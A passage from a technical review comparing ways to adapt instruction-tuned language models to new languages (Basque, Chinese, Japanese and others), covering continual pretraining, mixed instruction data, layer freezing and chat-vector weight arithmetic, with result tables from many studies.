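Something in the setup, perhaps the prompt format, probably depressed some of the Llama scores. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 34.0 on MMLU before the second phase, whereas Jindal and colleagues measured 63.8 for the same model. Llama 3 8B scored 23.1, slightly below chance, after training on Alpaca alone, but 59.8 after training on Alpaca and MultiAlpaca together.

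The team then tried to reduce the losses of the two developers' assistants. In one remedy, they mixed in English versions of the multilingual examples, equal to 10 percent of the dataset. In another, they used the same English instructions but had the original assistant write the answers, which a developer can do without the original training data.

| Second phase | Mistral, English | Mistral, multilingual | Llama, English | Llama, multilingual |
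|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (assistant as released) | 44.9 | 26.2 | 37.2 | 40.5 |
| MultiAlpaca only | 33.2 | 30.2 | 17.8 | 30.1 |
| Plus 10 percent English examples | 40.4 | 27.6 | 34.5 | 35.9 |
| Plus 5 percent with the assistant's answers | 39.4 | 29.8 | 23.6 | 34.8 |
| Plus 10 percent with the assistant's answers | 39.4 | 27.4 | 17.3 | 20.4 |
| Freezing the ten layers that instruction tuning had changed most | 29.4 | 26.3 | 30.6 | 32.0 |
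| LoRA | 34.1 | 32.1 | 14.2 | 7.5 |

English examples recovered most of the loss in both models, but no method fully restored English performance. For Llama, every version was worse than the original assistant in both columns, and the team advises developers to test an assistant in the other languages before deciding whether to train it. The ranking of methods also changed when the second phase used a different multilingual dataset on Mistral, where LoRA preserved English best.

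### Teaching an assistant to translate

In *LLaMAX2* (2025), Gao, Huang and colleagues also started from instruction-tuned models, but all their training instructions were requests to translate. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights on 0.8 billion tokens of sentence pairs covering 17 languages. The scores below are spBLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, averaged over translations from the other 16 languages.

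| Model | Into English | Into Chinese | Into Thai | Into Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.2 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 3.5 |
| 8B, full update | 9.7 | 9.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 8B, chosen layers only | 38.0 | 27.0 | 27.8 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.9 | 28.7 | 32.4 | 5.9 |
| 14B, full update | 40.4 | 25.0 | 19.3 | 13.0 |
| 14B, chosen layers only | 39.0 | 29.0 | 32.0 | 20.0 |

The full update badly damaged the smaller model's translation, even though the model was being trained only on translation. Gao and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, but that doesn't explain why the model failed at its new task. The larger model had some gains and some losses. The smaller model's training may have become unstable.

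Their own method freezes the middle layers of the network. When they trained one layer at a time, translation suffered most from changes to the middle layers, especially layer 20. The weights in the middle layers also reacted most strongly to the data. They therefore trained the four layers nearest the input first and then the fifteen nearest the output. Training both groups at once gave almost the same result for translation into English, 37.9 against 38.0.

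The resulting models, Qwen3-XPlus, performed about as well as the original Qwen3 on 15 tests of reasoning, including competition mathematics and programming. Their average over seven multilingual tests rose by 1.6 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger, while their multilingual instruction following fell by 1.2 and 0.1 points, respectively. Freezing the middle layers is a plausible reason why the models kept their reasoning ability, but the comparison on the 15 tests didn't include the fully updated models, so it can't show how much the freezing helped.

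A smaller experiment on code did compare the two methods, and the choice of data turned out to matter far more than the choice of layers. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Python examples from OpenThoughts, a public dataset, and separately on web-programming examples that they had generated. These are its scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems:

| Training data | Full update | Chosen layers only |
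|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-8B) | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| OpenThoughts | 24.0 | 25.2 |
| Web programming | 53.3 | 56.9 |

With OpenThoughts, the model lost about 30 points regardless of which layers were trained. With the web-programming data, training only the chosen layers produced a small gain instead of a small loss.

### Has anyone compared the two routes?

None of these studies trains one copy of an assistant on raw text and another on the same amount of instruction data, then gives both the same tests. The closest available comparison is across studies. The table compares IFEval results this way, using the earlier results of Jindal and colleagues on English news and of Yamaguchi and colleagues on web text in five languages.

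| Assistant | New training data | IFEval before | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | English news | 35.3 | 22.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | Web text | 67.5 | 45.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B Instruct | Web text | 76.3 | 44.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Multilingual instructions | 55.0 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Multilingual instructions | 73.5 | 18.2 |

The smallest and largest losses both come from fine-tuning on multilingual instructions, so the table doesn't favour either method. The comparison is also poor. Llama 3 8B Instruct starts at 35.3 in one study and 73.5 in the other, so the two teams can't have scored the test in the same way.

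A few other studies address the question indirectly. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports low-to-moderate forgetting after continual pretraining on specialised subjects and moderate forgetting after instruction tuning, but the pretraining covered subjects such as code rather than new languages. *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?* (2025) compares several ways of adapting models to low-resource languages, with in-context learning as its goal. Experiments on Basque include models trained on instructions but on no Basque text. For *ChocoLlama* (2024), a family of Dutch models, the developers pretrained Llama 3 further on Dutch and then post-trained it, but the result did not beat Meta's own Llama 3 assistant. They suspect that good instruction tuning matters more than further pretraining once a model already knows the language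 well.

Gao and colleagues report translation scores for Sailor2-8B-Chat and the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B assistant. Sailor2's developers pretrained a Qwen2.5 base model on another 500 billion tokens before turning it into an assistant. Sailor2 scored 24.1 on translation into Thai, against 20.5 for the Qwen2.5 assistant, but 0.5 on translation into English, against 31.1. The English score is so low that Sailor2 may often have answered in the wrong language. The two models also had different post-training, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the extra pretraining.

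A fair comparison would have to define what counts as the same amount of data. Instruction tuning trains the model only on the responses, so a million tokens of instructions with answers provide fewer training tokens than a million tokens of web pages. The test would also need questions about knowledge in the target language, because the two methods may not teach the same things. Qwen3-XPlus improved greatly at translating into Swahili, but the smaller model's score on graduate-level science questions in several languages fell from 35.9 to 34.3. Gao and colleagues conclude that translated sentences can't make up for missing knowledge of a subject.

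## Should one start from the base model or the instruction-tuned one?

An instruction-tuned model is usually the better starting point, as long as the new training mixes instructions with the raw text. The best evidence is a large study of Basque, in which assistants adapted this way did somewhat better than those built from a base model and gave fewer unsafe answers. When the team trained on the same text without the instructions, the model lost much of its ability to do arithmetic in English.

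### The usual order

Most developers adapt a base model to the target language before teaching it to follow instructions, so that training on raw text does not damage that ability. Recent examples include the Slovene model GaMS3, described in *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026), and *BYOL* (2026), a recipe for languages with little text. For its Qwen3 models, the Swallow Project has started from both base and instruction-tuned versions.

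In *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024) carried out every stage of developing a model for Basque. They updated all the weights of the Llama 3.1 8B base model in four passes over about 1.5 billion tokens of Basque and 300 million of English web text. Its average score on 12 Basque tests rose from 48.8 to 61.2, and its English average fell by 2 points.

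No large set of Basque instructions existed, so the researchers machine-translated 518,000 English instructions from SlimOrca, with answers by GPT-4, and 9,500 from No Robots, which people had written. They trained on these with LoRA, which had worked better than updating all the weights in early trials, then did preference training on 61,000 translated examples. A native speaker judged each model's replies to 100 Basque instructions.

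| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, unchanged | 6 | 26 | 68 |
| Base model, SlimOrca | 14 | 34 | 52 |
| Base model adapted to Basque, No Robots | 15 | 33 | 52 |
| Base model adapted to Basque, SlimOrca | 23 | 41 | 36 |
| The same, plus preference training | 30 | 37 | 33 |

Pretraining on Basque text first added 9 correct answers, and preference training added 7. The gap to English was still wide, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 91 of the same 100 instructions right in English. Corral and colleagues also applied the preference training to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and its correct answers in Basque fell from 6 to 2. They take this as a reason to start from a model adapted to the language. But they never pretrained the instruction-tuned model on Basque text, so the result is weak evidence about how well such a model would learn from it.

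Starting from the base model requires text in the target language, plus a translation system good enough to produce instructions and preference data in it. A developer can instead train a finished assistant on raw text and instructions at the same time. This requires just as much text, but the instructions can be in English and the assistant can write them itself. Sometimes only the second option is available. Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) point out in *IKnow* that Microsoft released no base model for Phi-4.

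### Eighteen Basque assistants

Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, compared the two routes. They used three starting models: the Llama 3.1 8B base model, the same model after continual pretraining on Basque, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained these on different mixtures of three kinds of data:

- Basque text, about 3.5 billion tokens, from the corpus behind the Latxa models
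- a million English instructions with answers, 350 million tokens
- Basque translations of those instructions, 503 million tokens

Leaving out mixtures that would repeat a model's earlier training gave 17 new models, plus the original assistant for comparison.

The English instructions came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Because the model was trained on many conversations that open with a marker for the user's turn, it writes a plausible user question when given only that marker, and can then answer it. Short descriptions of the assistant's job steered some of the questions towards mathematics, code, arithmetic or translation. Instructions from a stronger model might have worked better, but the new models could then have beaten Llama by learning from that model, which would have made the comparison less clear. The Basque-adapted base model translated the instructions.

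The English instructions added to the Basque text made up about 9 percent of the tokens and increased the computing time for training by 12 percent. Models trained on a larger set of 4 million instructions seemed to give worse replies in a small internal comparison.

Sainz and colleagues ran 27 standard tests, 14 in Basque, 9 in English and 4 in Spanish. They also opened a website where Basque speakers typed a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and chose the better one. In two weeks, about 1,680 people recorded 12,890 preferences. To turn these into a ranking, the team gave each model $i$ a strength $\theta_i$, chosen so that the formula below best fits the recorded choices:

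$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}, \qquad \text{score}_i = 400\,\theta_i + 1000$$

Under this formula, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 56 percent of comparisons, and one with a 300-point lead should win 68 percent. The team describes the scale as consistent with online Elo ratings, which use powers of 10. If the scores follow that convention, the expected win rates are 64 and 85 percent.

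Each cell in the table gives the average on the 14 Basque tests, then the score from the website. Base models have no website score because they can't hold a conversation.

| New training data | From the base model | From the base model adapted to Basque | From the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 61.4 | 51.8 / 722 |
| English instructions | | 60.9 / 1005 | |
| Basque instructions | 52.9 / 896 | 59.6 / 991 | 56.8 / 918 |
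| Both sets of instructions | 54.3 / 915 | 61.0 / 1008 | 57.5 / 936 |
| Basque text | | | 62.7 / 942 |
| Basque text, English instructions | 60.9 / 1017 | 59.4 / 1005 | 64.2 / 1038 |
| Basque text, Basque instructions | 59.0 / 985 | 59.5 / 982 | 63.7 / 1050 |
| Basque text, both sets | 61.2 / 1025 | 60.7 / 1022 | 64.2 / 1050 |

Basque text mattered most. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Basque text and English instructions raised its score by 12 points on the tests and 316 on the website, and the text alone accounts for 220 of the 316. Basque text added less to a model that was also trained on Basque instructions (7 points on the tests and 132 on the website), and it did not help the model that had already been trained on it.

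Instructions raised the test scores of the assistant trained on Basque text by only 1.0 to 1.5 points, but they added about 100 points on the website, whichever language the instructions were in. The difference is probably because most of the tests are multiple choice.

Trained on the same Basque text and instructions, the assistant scored 3 to 5 points higher than the base model on the tests and 21 to 65 points higher on the website. It also beat the usual order, in which the base model is trained on Basque first and instructions afterwards, by 3 to 4 points on the tests and 33 to 59 on the website. These leads are consistent but small. By the formula, a 60-point lead on the website means winning 54 percent of comparisons, or 59 percent on the Elo reading, and the smallest leads are close to the margin of error. The base model did almost equally well whether it learned Basque and instructions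 together or one after the other.

Meta's post-training probably explains the instruction-tuned model's advantage. Sainz and colleagues cite earlier work in which a base model trained on instructions sampled from an instruction-tuned model did about as well as that model in English. This didn't hold in Basque, so the instruction-tuned model must have learned something in Meta's post-training that a base model doesn't learn from a million of its conversations.

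### What happened to English and Spanish

The models that started from the assistant lost some English and Spanish. The table follows Llama 3.1 8B Instruct through four kinds of training.

| New training data | English arithmetic | English story understanding | Average of four Spanish tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 83.5 | 76.8 |
| Basque text | 68.4 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
| Basque text, English instructions | 81.2 | 76.3 | 72.7 |
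| Basque text, Basque instructions | 72.0 | 80.3 | 72.0 |
| Basque text, both sets | 84.8 | 74.1 | 73.0 |

English instructions saved most of the arithmetic but lowered scores on story understanding, and a test of everyday physics showed the same pattern. One of the nine English tests asks about Basque culture, which the models were learning. The average of the other eight fell from 79.0 to between 74.3 and 75.0 in all four cases, so the instructions changed which English skills suffered more than how much was lost overall. (These averages come from the individual scores, which don't match the English averages printed in the paper.)

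Instruction following also got worse in neighbouring languages. In *Merge and Conquer*, Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) ran translated versions of IFEval on the released 8B model, which they class as jointly trained on text and instructions. It scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in Basque (46.8 against 40.2) but lower in Galician (48.4 against 58.7), Catalan (46.7 against 52.0) and Spanish (57.1 against 63.8). They didn't test English.

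### Safety

To test safety, Sainz and colleagues wrote 50 prompts in Basque and English, some harmful and some that only looked harmful. They gave these to models trained on Basque text and English instructions, and three people judged the replies. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer.

| Model | Basque | English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8% | 4% |
| Adapted from the 8B assistant | 24% | 16% |
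| Adapted from the 8B base model | 44% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 20% | 8% |
| Adapted from the 70B assistant | 4% | 4% |

The original 8B assistant looks safe in Basque partly because it misunderstood the requests and gave incoherent, harmless replies. All the rates are multiples of 4 percent, which suggests that the test used about 25 harmful prompts and that one answer changes a rate by 4 points. Sainz and colleagues conclude that much of the safety training carries over from the assistant. That seems right for the large model, but the small one went from one unsafe answer to four in English.

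Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025), in *DIPLomA*, found a much larger difference. They gave the same 261,000 translated Basque instructions, mixed with English ones, to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and to the Basque-adapted base model of Corral and colleagues. The two followed Basque instructions about equally well, with 45 and 42 of 100 replies correct. The base model wrote better Basque, with 76 acceptable replies against 58, presumably because it alone had read Basque text. But it gave safe replies to only 15 of 100 harmful requests in English, while the adapted assistant managed 90 and the original 94. The instructions probably contained few harmful requests, so a model without Meta's safety training had little chance to learn to refuse them. A developer who starts from a base model has to supply that training too. (A model that Sarasua and colleagues made by weight arithmetic beat both.)

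### The 70-billion-weight model

Sainz and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on the Basque text and on English instructions that the model had written, but on no Basque instructions. They compared the resulting model with late-2024 versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Adapted to Basque | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine Basque tests | 68.1 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 85.5 |
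| Basque language proficiency | 43.6 | 68.0 | 74.3 | 81.6 |
| Knowledge of Basque culture | 53.5 | 77.7 | 74.8 | 80.5 |
| Website score, overall | | 1141 | 1188 | 1153 |
| Website score, quality of the Basque | | 1083 | 1093 | 1082 |

People rated the model's Basque as highly as that of the commercial models, and it was close to Claude overall. It improved most where the original model was weakest, in language proficiency and local culture, and its English arithmetic score stayed at 94.8. Training took 16,005 GPU-hours, about eight times as many as training an 8B model on the same kinds of data.

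### Putting the text inside the chat template

Chen and Lee (2024), in *InstructionCP*, tried a simpler way to protect an assistant from forgetting. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with ordinary next-token prediction, but wrapped each piece of text in the model's chat template, with an empty user turn, the text as the assistant's reply, and the end-of-answer token after it. They used 100 million tokens of Traditional Chinese and, separately, 70 million tokens of Japanese, and trained another copy of the model on the same data without the template.

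| Measure | Original | Without the template | With the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in Chinese to Chinese prompts | 9% | 49% | 99% |
| Conversation in English (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.8 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| Conversation in Chinese (MT-Bench) | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| Conversation in Japanese (MT-Bench) | 4.9 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| Toxicity of Chinese output | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Questions about Taiwan (TTQA) | 23.3 | 41.3 | 48.5 |
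| Chinese exam questions (TMMLU+) | 43.0 | 41.3 | 41.9 |

Without the template, the model drifted off topic and often failed to end its replies properly, but using the template kept its English conversation ability nearly intact. The Chinese and Japanese conversation scores overstate the improvement over the original model because GPT-4, the judge, was instructed to give 0 to any reply in the wrong language.

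The result is limited because the model was trained on questions and answers from instruction data, each as a separate text, rather than on ordinary web text. Chen and Lee say that the method needs text with a perplexity of 15 or less under the model, and suspect that it works because such text resembles what the model would write anyway. Text like this is scarce in many languages, and the model learns little from it. Its Chinese exam score didn't improve. The method may therefore be better at getting an assistant to answer in a language it has partly learned than at teaching it a new one.

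Other researchers have changed the training text. For specialised subjects, *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024) adds questions and answers about each document. Zhang and colleagues turned English documents into small exercises in the chat format, such as filling in a missing phrase. They tested small assistants with questions about the documents and scored the answers by their overlap with reference answers. On news articles, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 34.7 before training, 0.2 after plain next-token training with a full update, and between 35.5 and 36.8 after training on the exercises. But plain training did no such damage on scientific papers, or to Qwen3 1.7B on either set of documents. Zhang and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

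### Why these assistants did not collapse

OLMo 2 and Llama 2 Chat got much worse after further training on raw text, whereas the assistants of Sainz and colleagues improved. Much of this conflict disappears when the tests are comparable. One of the Basque models, which started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and was then trained only on Basque text, lost 18.8 points on English arithmetic. The smaller OLMo 2 assistant also lost an average of 18.8 points on a larger set of similar problems, though the exact match is a coincidence.

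This model looked successful because its website score rose from 722 to 942. That score measures conversation in Basque, and the original assistant was so poor at this that almost any Basque training would have helped. Sainz and colleagues didn't measure English conversation, where OLMo 2 lost the most, so their model may have lost as much there.

Mixing in instructions seems to explain the rest, probably in two ways. Basque and English instructions improved Basque conversation equally, so instructions in either language seem to keep the model replying as an assistant. But English instructions restored English arithmetic far more than Basque ones did, so they probably also worked as replay, with the assistant's own conversations replacing the original training data. Such replay doesn't help every model, however. When Aggarwal and colleagues mixed an assistant's own English answers into multilingual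 instruction data, Mistral kept more of its English, but Llama 3 gained little or nothing.

Instruction tuning after training on raw text may not work as well as mixing the two. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of adapting Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to Wolof. Instruction tuning alone raised the average over all tests from 0.31 to 0.35. Training on raw Wolof text and then instruction tuning lowered the average from 0.31 to 0.30 and safety from 0.44 to 0.34, with almost no gain in writing Wolof over instruction tuning alone. Instruction following fell from 0.54 to 0.25 with instruction tuning alone and to 0.22 with raw text first. Neither method mixed the text and instructions, so the comparison doesn't show whether mixing would have helped.

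The studies also differ in language, learning rate, batch size and amount of text, and any of these could account for part of the gap. A cleaner experiment would start several copies of one assistant on the same Basque text and change only the remaining tenth of the training tokens:

- more Basque text
- English web text
- English instructions with answers, as plain text
- the same instructions and answers in the chat template

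One more copy would be trained only on Basque text, all of it inside the template. If English web text protected arithmetic but not conversation, preserving English skills would depend on the language of the extra data. The format would matter for preserving the assistant's behavior if the instructions worked only in the template. Every copy would need tests of conversation, arithmetic and safety in both English and Basque. At about 1,900 GPU-hours each, all five runs would take less computing time in total than the 70B model did.

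## Can instruction following be added back by weight arithmetic?

Weight arithmetic can mostly restore instruction following with very little computation, though the resulting model usually follows English instructions less reliably than the original assistant did. The method needs three models of the same shape: a base model, an assistant fine-tuned from it, and the same base model after continual pretraining on the target language. Subtracting the base model's weights from the assistant's gives the chat vector. Adding this vector to the adapted model's weights turns that model into an assistant without any instruction data in the new language. This has produced good assistants in Chinese and Japanese, but it worked far less well in seven languages with much less text.

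### How the chat vector works

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, write the method in two lines:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{CP}} + \tau$$

Here $\theta_{\text{CP}}$ denotes the weights after continual pretraining and $\tau$ is the chat vector. The subtraction and addition combine weights at the same position in each model.

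An invented model with three weights shows how weight arithmetic can work and how it can fail. Suppose good chat behaviour means $w_2 + w_3 = 2.9$ and good command of the target language means $w_1 + w_3 = 1.8$.

| Model | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | Chat (target 2.9) | Language (target 1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Assistant | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
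| Chat vector | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | |
| Base after language training | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| The same, plus chat vector | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Base after longer language training | 2.3 | 2.0 | -0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| The same, plus chat vector | 2.3 | 2.3 | -0.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

After the short language training, the sum of the model's weights and the chat vector misses each target by only 0.1, because the two kinds of training mostly changed different weights. The longer run reached the same language score by changing $w_3$, which the chat behaviour also uses, so adding the chat vector no longer restores that behaviour.

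The general case is similar. Let $\delta = \theta_{\text{CP}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$ be the change from language training, and let $f$ be the score that a model gives to some next token. For small changes,

$$f(\theta_{\text{base}}+\delta+\tau) \approx f(\theta_{\text{chat}}) + \big[f(\theta_{\text{CP}}) - f(\theta_{\text{base}})\big] + \delta^\top H\,\tau$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $f$. On a chat prompt, the merged model therefore gives the assistant's own score, plus whatever the language training did to the base model's score on that prompt, plus a term for how the two changes interact. The method works if both additions are small. The interaction term doubles when either change doubles, so one would expect trouble after long adaptation.

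Post-training does change the weights very little. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, compared base and instruction-tuned models with the ratio

$$\sigma = \frac{\sum |W_{\text{base}} - W_{\text{chat}}|}{\sum |W_{\text{base}}| + \sum |W_{\text{chat}}|}$$

and found an average of 0.016 for Llama 3.1 8B. Since the denominator counts the weights of both models, the typical difference is about 3 percent of a typical weight. That the two changes hardly interact is harder to establish. Huang and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and rely on the results to support it.

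The arithmetic also has practical limits. New tokens have no counterpart in the original models, so a developer who adds them has to leave the embedding layer out of at least part of the sum. The subtraction requires a public base model, which Phi-4 and the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 don't have.

### Results in Chinese and Korean

Huang and colleagues trained the Llama 2 13B base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. For comparison, they also instruction-tuned the adapted model on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and responses, most of them written by GPT-4, and gave Llama 2 Chat the same Chinese pretraining and instruction tuning. GPT-4 graded each model's answers to 80 translated questions from 0 to 10. A separate safety test used 200 Chinese prompts on each of seven topics, such as insults and crime, and the table averages the unsafe replies over those topics.

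| Model | Answer quality | Unsafe replies | Safety replies in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Chinese text, instruction tuning | 6.13 | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| Base, Chinese text, chat vector | 7.03 | 6.1% | 62.6% |
| Base, Chinese text, instruction tuning, chat vector | 7.37 | 3.4% | 100% |
| Llama 2 Chat, Chinese text, instruction tuning | 6.46 | 7.9% | 99.9% |

Adding the chat vector alone improved answer quality more than fine-tuning on 80,000 Chinese instructions, and combining the two worked best. The gain in safety was even larger, presumably because the vector carries the effects of Meta's safety training, while the instruction data contained little safety material. An automatic classifier scored toxicity from 0 to 1, and the adapted base model averaged 0.16. Adding the chat vector reduced this to 0.07, whereas pretraining Llama 2 Chat itself on the Chinese text gave 0.11.

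In the second row, more than a third of the replies to the safety prompts were not in Chinese. The problem was much worse in Chinese-LLaMA, which another team had adapted. With the chat vector, it answered only 20.9 percent of the safety prompts in Chinese. Adding only half the vector raised this to 99.9 percent, but the quality score fell from 7.07 to 4.61. Halving the vector avoided this loss only when the model had also been instruction-tuned in Chinese. It then scored 7.89 with half the vector and 7.86 with all of it.

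The vector also seems to carry the ability to hold a conversation over several turns. The Chinese instruction data contained only single exchanges. In a single example, the model built from Llama 2 Chat forgot the phrase "lightning bolt" after a user asked it to remember it, while the model with the chat vector recalled the phrase later.

In a smaller experiment on Llama 2 7B, Huang and colleagues measured English as well as Chinese:

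| Model | English answers | Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 7.91 | 5.23 |
| Base, Chinese text, instruction tuning | 1.64 | 6.33 |
| Base, Chinese text, chat vector | 7.04 | 6.58 |

The merged model lost 0.87 points in English, far less than the instruction-tuned one. Huang and colleagues also argue that the vector preserves knowledge, because accuracy on Chinese exam questions did not fall. But the three models they tested scored between 25.9 and 27.3, barely above the 25 expected from guessing among four options, so there was hardly any measured knowledge to lose.

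The method also worked on other models. A Korean version of Llama 2 scored 6.08 with the chat vector, against 4.15 with instruction tuning. Breeze, a Chinese model built on Mistral 7B, has a different vocabulary from Mistral, so the team left out the embeddings and added only half of the vector. The resulting model still scored 7.77, against 7.34 for Breeze's own instruction-tuned version.

Huang and colleagues had no human judges, beyond any human input to the original benchmarks, and could not compare the vector with preference training in Chinese. They leave open whether the vector can replace that training.

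### Learning the update on the base model

Wu and colleagues start from the opposite end. They want to fine-tune an assistant, so they fine-tune its base model and add the resulting change to the assistant:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + (\theta_{\text{tuned base}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Rearranging the terms gives $\theta_{\text{tuned base}} + \tau$, the same formula as the chat vector method, but the training data differs. Wu and colleagues used 2,000 instructions with answers and no raw text, and tested the models on 19 benchmarks of mathematics, code and knowledge. The scores below are averages of the full-update and LoRA results.

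| Model | Untouched assistant | Fine-tuned directly | Change learned on base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.6 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.2 | 28.1 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.4 | 47.5 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |

The advantage over direct fine-tuning is consistent but ranges from 0.2 to 3.7 points, and the gain over the untouched assistant never exceeds 1.4 points. To explain the advantage, Wu and colleagues tracked the training of Qwen3 8B. At the start, the loss was 22.6 percent higher on the assistant than on the base model, and the gradient was 3.25 times as large. They conclude that instruction tuning makes a model resist new data. A simpler reading is that the assistant began further from the style of the new answers, which produced larger gradients.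 We can learn little from either reading about training on raw text in a new language, and none of the 19 benchmarks tests instruction following directly.

Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026) fill part of this gap with an experiment on raw text in *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*. They trained LoRA updates for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 17,000 plain-text Portuguese reports on oil-well drilling. They trained some updates directly on the assistant and others on its base model, then added the base-model updates to the assistant. They asked the models questions about drilling reports and scored the answers by BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer.

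For both models, the update learned on the base model gave better answers at every checkpoint. When Guerra and colleagues trained the assistant directly and applied the update in full, the resulting model always scored below the original assistant.

They also varied the strength of the update, multiplying it by a factor $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \lambda\,\Delta W$$

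For the update learned on the base model, Qwen scored 71.9 at $\lambda = 0.3$ and 68.8 at full strength, and Llama scored 68.5 at $\lambda = 0.4$ and 63.2 at full strength. Full strength, which is the plain chat vector recipe, left Qwen no better than the untouched assistant on this test and made Llama worse. Most of the loss at high strength was in precision, which falls when an answer contains material the reference lacks. The models may have started to ramble in the style of the reports.

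These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance because the team chose the best strength and checkpoint using the same questions it reports scores on. BERTScore also does not check whether an answer is true. Both models already knew Portuguese, so they learned trade jargon rather than a new language. For both models, an update trained on questions and answers about drilling scored higher than the one trained on raw text, with best scores of 75.7 and 75.5. Combining the two updates helped only Llama, which reached 76.0.

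### Two Japanese reasoning models

A chat vector can come from any model made from the same base, including a reasoning model. The Japanese company rinna pretrained the Qwen2.5 32B base model on 18 billion tokens, which rinna's *Qwen2.5 Bakeneko 32B* model card describes as a mixture of Japanese and English. It then borrowed the reasoning of QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had built from the same base. rinna's *QwQ Bakeneko 32B* (2025) gives the recipe:

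$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{Bakeneko}} + 0.8\,(\theta_{\text{QwQ}} - \theta_{\text{Qwen2.5}})$$

The sum leaves out the embedding layer. The company then did a short round of preference training on 1,300 examples generated by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It also made a merged version from a distilled R1 model, which was trained to imitate R1's answers. Japanese MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10, and the last column is the average score on a set of ordinary Japanese tasks.

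| Model | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, several turns | Japanese tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (base) | | | 79.46 |
| The same after Japanese pretraining | | | 79.18 |
| QwQ-32B | 8.58 | 8.25 | 76.12 |
| QwQ Bakeneko 32B | 8.81 | 8.52 | 78.31 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen2.5 32B | 7.39 | 6.88 | 73.51 |
| Bakeneko version of the distilled R1 | 8.58 | 8.19 | 77.43 |

Both merged models beat the reasoning models used in the merges. The Japanese pretraining had not improved the base model's score on Japanese tasks, so the source of the gain is unclear. The 1,300 extra examples may account for some of it, especially in conversation.

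ABEJA, another Japanese company, did more pretraining. In *Qwen2.5-32B/7Bの日本語継続事前学習*, a Japanese conference abstract, 大谷, 服部 and colleagues (2025) pretrained Qwen2.5 32B Instruct on about 100 billion tokens of Japanese and English and added a chat vector to improve its instruction following. The model scored 8.294 on Japanese MT-Bench and beat the 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5 assistant on their benchmarks overall. But its Japanese answers sometimes contained Chinese words, which the team suspects came from the chat vector or the original model's training data.

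ABEJA built *ABEJA-QwQ32b-Reasoning-Japanese-v1.0* (2025) by adding QwQ's chat vector to this Japanese model and training the result further. NEDO, a Japanese government agency that supports industrial research, reports that the resulting model scored 8.669 on Japanese MT-Bench, against a target of 8.278.

*Qwen3 Swallow* (2026), the Swallow team's release page for its Japanese reasoning models, compares them with both of these. It reports no obvious weaknesses in either, and QwQ Bakeneko did especially well on knowledge of Japan. The team calls chat vectors "highly effective" but sees limited use for them as a general recipe, because a vector works only within one model family. For example, a developer who adapts Llama to Japanese can't use one to add QwQ's reasoning.

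### Where merging did worse

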